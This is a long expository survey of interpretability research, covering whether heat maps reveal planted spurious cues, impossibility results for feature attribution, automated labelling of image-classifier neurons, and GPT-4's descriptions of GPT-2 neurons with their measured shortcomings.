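In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test, which was whether explanations could alert people to a cue they did not know about. This required planted ground truth, a property that researchers deliberately train into a model to test whether a method finds it.

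The researchers used about 12,000 hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, about 5,800 knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of one class, which was "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images that the model assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the class with the artifact. They kept models for which more than 85 percent of the images switched. For comparison, they trained clean models, for which fewer than 10 percent had to switch for every artifact and every class.

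They then computed heat maps with four attribution methods and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. Their measure, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average similarity to the ideal map when the artifact is in the picture:

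| Method | Hands, tag: relying model | Hands, tag: clean model | Dogs, tag: relying model | Dogs, tag: clean model | Hands, blur: relying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it, so a bright tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. On the dog photographs, the clean model's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the relying model's. The maps' likeness to edge detectors may partly explain why they mark a tag the model ignores, since a printed tag has sharp edges.

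The blur scores are low, with no method above 0.35 on any of the three datasets. This is partly because a heat map scores individual pixels, while blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels. Even an ideal map would only highlight the whole background, leaving the viewer to guess whether the model was responding to the background's colour, brightness, contents or sharpness. The exact figures are less certain than they appear, because another table in the appendix, with different names for the measures, lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

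### When the artifact is not in the picture

A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at ordinary images. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues used images without the artifact to compare the maps of models that relied on it with those of clean models. If the maps were very similar, a user could not tell from them that a model relied on the artifact. For the tag on hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods.

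They conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. The similarity scores alone support this only for guided backpropagation. The other methods' scores count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so their maps did differ. But a real user has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and even an odd-looking map would not show that the problem is a hospital tag.

The experiment also tested two other kinds of explanation, including TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a supplied concept. When the researchers supplied the hidden cues as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for models that relied on a cue and for clean models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

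The remaining method, influence functions, ranks training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image. If the test image has a tag, most of the top-ranked images have one too. But someone has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images share, which is easy only if they already suspect the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned that the model might rely on an artifact. Without an explanation, both the warned and unwarned groups gave models that relied on an artifact a median rating of 4. In the unwarned group, every type of explanation lowered that median to 3. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale,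 and people who saw influential training images also gave clean models a 3. In the warned group, only people who used TCAV clearly rejected the models that relied on an artifact, with a median rating of 2.

### Signals that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations hold more information than these results suggest. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a toy task with simple shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while a perfect heat map scored 1. The size of this problem probably depends on the images, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random pictures.

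Cardozo and colleagues instead replaced the human viewer with a neural network classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 image models to rely on it and 100 to ignore it. They then trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind for training and from the other 30 for testing, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

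With heat maps from integrated gradients, accuracy was 72 to 83 percent on one dataset of simple shapes and 99 to 100 percent on another. On the second dataset, it was at least 98 percent even for images that had no artifact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious sign of a problem in those maps.

This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's heat maps, at least for small models and synthetic pictures. But it doesn't solve the problem of the unknown artifact. The second network learned from dozens of models that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on that same artifact, so it is essentially a probe that takes heat maps as input. It also outputs only yes or no, so a user who got a "yes" would still need to find out what the model relied on.

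### An impossibility theorem

The functions f and g had the same scores at one input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result, with consequences for integrated gradients and SHAP. It concerns questions about what happens near a particular input, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan or whether changing a watermark would affect a diagnosis.

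In a one-input example, suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and the output is 5 at both. Completeness requires the score to be 5 − 5 = 0. One model might output 5 everywhere. Another model's output might fall from 5 to 4 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then climb steeply, passing 5 at an input of 1 and reaching 6 at 1.1. Near the actual input, the first model's output doesn't depend on the feature and the second's is very sensitive to it, yet both get a score of zero. Changing either model's output at the baseline could give it any other score without changing its behaviour near 1.

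The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the question is about. An all-black image normally does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

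Under these conditions, no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing.

This worst-case result shows that the scores mislead for some models, but trained networks might not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising an individual feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (the method from the wolf example) sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, and people reading a heat map usually look at whole regions.

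All the common attribution methods are still correct for a linear model, and gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes. Knowing more about the model or its training could also help. The most direct option is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives five random tries a chance of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent, of detecting such a sensitivity, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, the same guarantee takes about 20,000 tries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Repeated testing is therefore practical for checking a watermark that someone already suspects, but not for searching every combination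 of pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about feature rankings when features are correlated. If every X-ray with a certain tag also comes from a certain scanner, one model may rely on the tag and another, equally accurate model on the scanner. No single ranking of these cues is then correct for both models. The proof is four lines long, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. The result matters most to people who want to draw conclusions about the data or about a model that they will retrain, and less to an auditor with a single fixed model.

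### Where, but not what

Defenders of attribution can accept many of these results. In their view, a heat map shows where the evidence is, and it was a mistake to expect it to show what the evidence is. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' recommendation to use heat maps for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue. The user should choose images that contain the cue and compute the map for the class associated with it. Because of the false alarms, it would also be sensible to remove the cue and run the model again.

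Concept relevance propagation is an attempt to show what a network responds to, as well as where. It builds on a method that passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels, dividing it among the units of each layer according to their contribution. Concept relevance propagation lets the score pass through only one chosen unit in a middle layer, which produces a heat map for that unit. It also collects the images in which the unit contributed most to the output. If a unit's map highlighted the hospital tag, and its example images were X-rays of different hands with the same tag, a viewer could probably recognise the cue. The examples might even reveal a blur, because viewers could see what all the backgrounds had in common.

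A person still has to look at the examples and describe what they have in common, which is difficult if the unit is polysemantic. The relevance scores also share some weaknesses with ordinary heat maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that, in ReLU networks without bias terms, one common way of calculating the scores gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

Adebayo has since turned to building models that are easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), with Adebayo as last author, describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model is trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so it learns to represent missing information. A user can therefore mask a word to measure how much it matters without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which an all-black image may well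 be for an image classifier. To show what information a prediction relies on, a separate module routes predictions through a library of more than 33,000 concepts, along with a channel for information the library doesn't cover.

According to the company, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The approach does not help with existing models. A cue missing from the library would presumably end up in the unnamed channel.

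An algorithm can also propose the concepts for an existing image classifier. One such method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and groups the similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tested the segmentation, which isolated the hospital tag in only 25 percent of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

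## Image classifiers: naming neurons from a list, grouping patches without names

A person can interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and describing what they share, but a network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers have automated parts of this work in two ways. Some compare each neuron with a list of named concepts, which immediately gives the neuron a label, but only if the right concept is on the list. Others use an algorithm to group images, or pieces of images, that the network treats alike. This can reveal concepts nobody expected, but a person has to work out what each group means.

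### Matching neurons to 1,197 concepts

In a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, each neuron applies the same filter at every position in the picture. The output is a grid of numbers, called an activation map, that shows where the neuron responds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with pictures in which people had already marked where each concept appears.

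The pictures came from Broden, a collection assembled from several labelled datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures and hundreds of objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each neuron, the method enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and keeps only the places where the activation is in the top 0.5 percent of that neuron's values. These places form a mask M, which the method compares with the mask L for each concept:

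IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If the neuron's mask has 400 pixels, the concept's mask has 600, and they share 200, the union has 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels and the score is 200/800 = 0.25. The actual score uses pixel totals from the whole dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, a low threshold that 39 shared pixels would exceed in the example. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

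They checked the labels with human raters on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. They considered only neurons for which people had agreed on a description. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches per neuron and judged whether a label described most of them:

| | First convolutional layer | Fifth convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with an agreed description | 57 of 96 | 194 of 256 |
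| Human-written labels accepted | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 71% |

The longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks these neurons down by type. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 responded to colours, while in the fifth, 114 of the 194 responded to objects. Broden has few words for simple patterns, which partly explains the poor result in the first layer. In some cases, the label and the human description both seemed reasonable, as with one neuron that the method labelled "crosswalk" and people described as "horizontal lines". A shirt with horizontal stripes should activate this neuron if it detects horizontal lines but not if it detects crosswalks, and the top patches alone may not show which description is right.

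Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether it makes sense to look for concepts in individual neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the fifth layer, which replaced each neuron's output with a mixture of all 256 outputs. The rotation loses no information, so a network that reverses it afterwards classifies images exactly as before. But the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80 percent. In this network, neurons match the listed concepts much better than random directions do, though directions chosen in some other way might match them better still.

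### A chameleon that turned out to be Chinese text

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. Such a neuron may get no label or, worse, a wrong one if another concept fits well enough.

INVERT, the method introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), needs labels for whole images but no pixel masks. To compare a neuron with a concept, it pairs every image that shows the concept with every image that doesn't. The score is the share of pairs in which the neuron responds more strongly to the image with the concept. If a neuron's responses are 5 and 2 for two truck images and 3 and 1 for two other images, the truck image gets the stronger response in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. This measure is the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. INVERT can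 also combine labels with "and", "or" and "not", so a neuron might get the description "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck".

INVERT's best label for one neuron in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with watermarks, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin letters, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is also among the three most strongly connected to the class "carton", so the network probably uses watermarks as a cue for cartons.

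The first label, "African chameleon", showed no sign of the problem. It passed INVERT's significance test, which rejects labels that fit no better than chance, but the test can't compare a label with concepts missing from the list. Bykov and colleagues knew to add Chinese text because earlier research had found that ImageNet models respond to it.

INVERT usually chooses the right name for a neuron when that name is on its list. Researchers can check this on a classifier's output neurons, because each one stands for a known class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT chose the correct class name 73 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 20 percent for Network Dissection. However, the masks used for Network Dissection in this test were rough, made from rectangular boxes around the objects. On two networks trained to outline objects, both methods were correct more than 95 percent of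 the time.

### From a word list to free descriptions

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) makes the list easier to extend because nobody has to label images for each new word. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. CLIP is trained on captioned images to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors, so it can score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron with the word whose scores across a set of images best match the neuron's activations. The standard list is the 20,000 most common English words.

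In an evaluation of 500 random neurons, the chosen word was a good match for 65.5 percent on average. The labels depend heavily on the word list. Oikarinen and Weng scored how close the labels for output neurons were in meaning to the true class names, with identical texts scoring 1. The average was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with only the class names. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, and they warn that it may not work for specialised subjects such as astronomical images. It doesn't use the location of a neuron's response within the picture, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify.

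Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the list. They showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. The researchers then trained a captioning model on these descriptions. Their method, MILAN, looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the highlighted regions E:

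log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give for these regions, while the second penalises descriptions that people give for many neurons. Suppose "dogs" has a probability of 0.30 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "ears of German shepherds" has 0.05 and 0.001. "Dogs" is 3 times as likely as usual and "ears of German shepherds" is 50 times as likely, so the more specific description scores higher. The full penalty produced awkward sentences, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied the second term by 0.2, which would make "dogs" score higher in this example.

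MILAN can produce descriptions that no list is likely to include, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It does less well with things missing from its training data, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Its descriptions still helped researchers find neurons that respond to faces in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. The researchers also removed neurons whose descriptions suggested they were picking up a misleading correlation with text in the images. According to MIT CSAIL's *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, accuracy on images with this correlation rose by 5 percent. This improvement is better evidence for the descriptions than how convincing they sound.

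*Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) combines three existing models to describe a neuron, which avoids training a new captioning model. BLIP captions the images that activate the neuron most, as well as crops of the regions that activate it. GPT-3.5 summarises what the captions have in common and proposes five descriptions. Stable Diffusion generates ten new images for each description, and the method runs these through the network under study. It then selects a description whose images activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original images.

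| Method | Source of the words | What people or other models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Fixed list of 1,197 concepts | People mark the concepts in each picture |
| INVERT | Labels of the image set, alone or combined | People label whole images |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any word list | CLIP scores each word for each image |
| MILAN | Captioning model | People write about 60,000 descriptions to train it |
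| Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 | BLIP writes captions and Stable Diffusion makes test images |

Generating new images is an improvement because it tests a description's predictions on images that weren't used to produce it. But the test only chooses between five candidates, so it selects one even if all five are wrong.

Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the labels from four of these methods (all but INVERT) on a scale from 1 to 5. For neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, Describe-and-Dissect averaged above 4.1, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, and MILAN below 3.3. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as best about half the time. But they saw only each neuron's top ten images, so the ratings measure how well a label fits those images. They don't measure whether the neuron also responds to other things.

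Comparing labels with human descriptions can also mislead, because a method may score well by giving vague labels. Bai and colleagues took 103 neurons from MILAN's dataset for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, and measured how close each method's labels were to the descriptions. Labelling every neuron "depictions" gave a better average score (0.786) than Describe-and-Dissect (0.777), MILAN (0.770) or CLIP-Dissect (0.739). People had often described the same neuron so differently that a vague word was the safest choice.

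### Groups that have no names

All of these methods start from a neuron and look for words, whereas *Towards Automatic Concept-Based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) starts from images. Its method, ACE, cuts images of one class, such as "basketball", into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and saves the activation. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations, and ACE discards segments that fit poorly. Finally, ACE uses TCAV to score each group by whether moving an activation towards that group raises the class score.

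For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. An investigator choosing concepts by hand might well have tested only the ball.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the groups made sense to people. Participants almost always spotted a segment that did not belong with the others, but when asked to describe a group in one word, only a little over half used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, some people wrote "human" or "person" and others "face" or "head". So people can agree that pictures belong together and still disagree about what the group means. This disagreement matters when someone uses the name to predict how the network will treat a new picture, such as a person seen from behind.

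ACE can only group what its segmentation isolates, which is why it struggled with the stripes and blur in the hidden-cue experiments. Its clustering also puts each segment in a single group, although a segment that shows a wheel on grass contains two concepts. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows mixtures. It cuts pictures into patches and puts the patches' activations into a table A, with one row per patch and one column per neuron. It then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to A:

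A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a direction that stands for a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Suppose there are three neurons and two concepts, with directions (1, 2, 0) for wheels and (0, 1, 3) for grass:

| Patch | Amount of wheel | Amount of grass | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 0 | (2, 4, 0) |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 3) |
| Wheel on grass | 1 | 1 | (1, 3, 3) |

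The second neuron responds to all three patches, so it looks polysemantic on its own. The factorisation separates the two concepts by using all three neurons together. CRAFT starts with only the last column and has to find the rest. This example has only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the concepts, but real activations usually allow several. The investigator also has to decide how many concepts to look for. A person supplies the words "wheel" and "grass" after looking at the patches with the largest amounts of each concept.

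To find out which concepts matter to the output, CRAFT randomly reduces the amounts in U, rebuilds the activations and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score is due to each concept. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can apply the factorisation recursively, repeating it at an earlier layer on only the patches with a lot of that concept. It can also draw a heat map for each concept, much as concept relevance propagation does for each unit.

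Fel and colleagues tested whether people who had seen the explanations could better predict the classifier's answers for new images, which is a more demanding test than spotting an odd patch out. CRAFT clearly improved predictions in two of three scenarios. COCKATIEL, also from 2023, applies the same kind of factorisation to text classifiers and removes parts of the text to find which words a concept depends on.

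### Neurons that switch on and off together

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, group whole pictures by which neurons are on. In networks that replace negative values with zero, a neuron is on (1) if its value is positive and off (0) otherwise. The distance between two pictures is the number of neurons whose states differ. With five neurons, the pattern 10110 is at distance 1 from 10100 and distance 4 from 01101.

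The method works in three steps:

- The investigator picks a target picture, and the method finds its nearest neighbours by this distance, usually five to ten pictures including the target.
- Among neurons that are in the same state for all these pictures, it selects those whose state is least common in the rest of the data, usually 9 to 15.
- It collects every picture with the same states on the selected neurons. Chang and colleagues call this group a relaxed decision region.

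A group can include pictures from several of the classes that the network learned. One group contains pictures from the classes "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", which, according to Chang and colleagues, share "a person with a stick". Another contains several dog breeds and a picture of gymnastics bars, and the neurons respond to the legs in each picture. The same approach suggested why a network had mistaken a French bulldog for a Saluki, a long-legged breed. In the "legs" example, Chang and colleagues found that ACE picked out parts that helped with classification but had no consistent meaning across the pictures.

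The groups' consistency was tested on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, by checking whether pictures in a group showed the same breed as the target. In ResNet-50, 41 percent did. Taking the nearest pictures instead gave 33 percent with the on/off distance and 17 percent with the ordinary distance between activations. The dataset has 37 breeds, so random groups would score about 3 percent.

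The networks had therefore learned information about breeds without being trained to. Still, most pictures in a typical group showed a different breed from the target, so naming the group after the target's breed would usually be wrong. The pictures might share a coat colour or a pose instead. Chang and colleagues chose the names themselves, and the main paper reports no test of whether other people would see the same thing in a group or could use it to predict the network's behaviour.

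### Different pictures, different answers

Every method in this section also depends on which pictures the investigator uses. Oikarinen and Weng show how large the effect can be. They labelled the output neurons of the same network with the same list of 1,000 class names and changed only the images:

| Image set | Correct class names |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% |

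CIFAR-100 contains only tiny pictures, none of them of dogs or birds, although many of the network's classes are dog breeds or bird species. CLIP-Dissect still named 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons correctly. It also identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP also scored those pictures as more heron-like than the rest. Network Dissection could not have done this, because a neuron's overlap with a concept is always zero when the concept appears in none of the pictures.

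The correct answers were known in this experiment. But for a neuron in a middle layer, someone using only CIFAR-100 would get a list of labels with no indication that half of them might change with better pictures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied the problem more broadly in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023). They explained the same models with different sets of labelled images and often got different explanations. They recommend using images similar to the model's training data, which is difficult if a company hasn't released that data. They also found that many commonly used concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A classifier that recognises bathrooms may not have learned to recognise every small object in them, so an explanation based on those objects could sound sensible but be false.

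In studies by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants struggled with explanations that used many concepts, and the researchers suggest a maximum of about 32. A longer word list is more likely to include the right concept, but an explanation that used hundreds of concepts would be of little use to most readers.

### Training concepts to be easier to describe

Researchers now train sparse autoencoders on vision models to find directions to describe, and a newer captioning model can replace the one in Describe-and-Dissect without any other change. Better captions should reduce mistakes like the noodle dishes, but they won't help if the image set lacks the picture that would reveal a neuron's other role.

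Another option is to change the network so that its concepts are easier to put into words. ECO-Concept, a 2025 method for text classifiers, learns concepts without labels while it learns its task. A language model then judges how understandable the concepts are, and further training uses these judgments to improve them. The language model Steerling-8B is based on a similar idea, but it starts from a built-in concept library.

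The ECO-Concept paper reports that the method's concepts are easier to understand than those of comparable methods, and that the classifier still performs well. This addresses the weakness of ACE and CRAFT, which can find a group that nobody can name. But training also favors concepts that are familiar to a language model. If the most useful cue in the data is unfamiliar, training might replace it with a more ordinary one, or the cue might remain in the network under a description that only partly fits. Like Steerling-8B, ECO-Concept doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

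## GPT-2's neurons described by GPT-4

Language models can describe neurons in other language models, much as captioning models describe neurons in image classifiers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 worked without labels or a list of concepts. Since nobody could check that many descriptions by hand, they automated the checking too.

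### Describe, predict, compare

The procedure has three steps for each neuron:

- GPT-4 receives texts that activate the neuron strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. EleutherAI, an open research group, explains the format: each token has its own line, followed by the neuron's activation on that token.
- A second model, the simulator, receives the description and some text, but not the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
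- A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, which is the description's score.

If a<sub>i</sub> is the actual activation on token i, s<sub>i</sub> is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are the averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)(s<sub>i</sub> − s̄) / √(Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)² × Σ(s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the tokens "on", "Monday", "or" and "Thursday" are 0, 8, 0 and 4. From the description "Monday", the simulator predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0. The averages are 3 for the actual activations and 2 for the predictions, and the correlation is 40/√(44 × 48), or 0.87. So a description can score well even if it misses one of the two words that activate the neuron.

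OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 did not explain many interesting neurons well. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable model to write the descriptions, and when they asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Training the explained model with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) also raised scores. The researchers hoped the method would eventually help detect safety problems in the largest models, but said it was a long way from detecting something like dishonesty.

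"Language models can explain neurons in language models" lists problems that a better describing model might not solve. A neuron could represent a concept for which people have no word, or do something too complicated for a short description. The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what effect it then has. For example, "responds to full stops" could describe a neuron that makes the model start the next word with a capital letter or one that helps it count sentences.

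### A perfect score for 5 percent of the passages

GPT-4 saw only texts that strongly activated each neuron, which can make a description look far better than it is. Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 passages. Fifty are legal clauses, including the 20 that activate it most, and the other 950 are recipes, football reports and train timetables. Someone who reads only the top 20 will describe the neuron as "legal clauses". That description fits all 20 passages but only 5 percent of the 1,000 that activate the neuron.

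The simulation score probably won't reveal this. Huang, Geiger and colleagues report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. In our example, the top five are all legal clauses. The chance that at least one of the five random texts comes from the other 950 is about 5 × 950/1,000,000, or 0.5 percent, so about 99.5 percent of the time the test contains nothing that could count against the description.

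Descriptions can also be too broad. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that one of the five random texts exposes the mistake is again about 0.5 percent.

Strong activations may matter more than weak ones, which would be a reason to concentrate on them. But weak activations can add up. If the 50 legal clauses activate the neuron at 10 on average and the other 950 passages at 2, the legal clauses contribute 500 to the total activation and the other passages contribute 1,900. A reader who sampled 20 passages at random from all 1,000 would find about one legal clause and would be unlikely to settle on "legal clauses" as the description.

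### Errors in the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested how often this kind of error occurs in practice. By their count, about 1,700 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and they took a random sample of 300. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the description. They then calculated two shares:

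- **Precision** is the share of fitting phrases that activated the neuron. It averaged 0.64.
- **Recall** is the share of activating phrases that fit the description. It averaged 0.50.

Even among the top 0.6 percent of neurons, about a third of the phrases that fit a neuron's description didn't activate it, and half of the phrases that did activate it didn't fit the description. One neuron with the description "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, though the sentence names no day.

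F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, F1 fell to 0.00, so the descriptions do contain information about their neurons. But within this top group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), so users could not have filtered out the bad ones by raising the simulation score threshold.

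The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, since OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that the descriptions weren't meant to cover. Weak activations don't explain the low precision, since a neuron for days of the week should have activated on "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. For example, they copied neuron values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

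For most tasks, copying the neurons with the best-matching descriptions changed the answers about as often as copying random neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than those Huang and colleagues chose by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words.

This is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it may seem, because the model spreads the information over many neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and even the directly chosen neurons worked only in large groups. The description "activates on years" could be true of a neuron that is only a tiny part of the model's representation of the year. But the result counts against using such descriptions to control a model, and Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding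 causal effects.

Huang and colleagues also object that the wording is vague. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A person could ask the author what they meant. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, although most people who need to understand a model would then need training to read its explanations.

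### Other texts, other effects, other meanings

The choice of texts can mislead even someone who looks at many more than the top 20. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the same direction seemed to mean different things in different datasets. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes these apparent concepts as entirely unrelated.

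The BERT study suggests distinguishing directions that match a concept within one dataset from directions that match it in all text. For example, a neuron that responds to formal language would look like a contract detector in a collection of contracts and recipes, and like an encyclopedia detector in a collection of football reports and encyclopedia entries. Neither label would predict the neuron's responses to new text. Here the broader description "formal language" would fit both datasets, but a neuron could also have two separate roles.

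PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) gives a neuron several descriptions, so it can describe separate roles. The similarity between these descriptions also indicates how polysemantic the neuron is, since a neuron with one role should get descriptions that are close in meaning. Feldhus and Kopf, who both worked on PRISM, recommend this kind of detail because a feature might represent different concepts at different strengths of activation. For the neuron in our example, PRISM could list legal clauses, recipes and football reports separately, provided that it worked from some texts that activate the neuron more weakly.

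A longer list still covers only inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed output-centered descriptions, which describe a feature by how it affects the model's output. Such descriptions could settle the question about the full-stop neuron, because a neuron that makes capital letters more likely has a different effect from one that counts sentences. They tested their descriptions by comparing activations on matching and non-matching texts, and by changing the feature to see what happened to the output. They also asked people whether the effect on the output agreed with the description.

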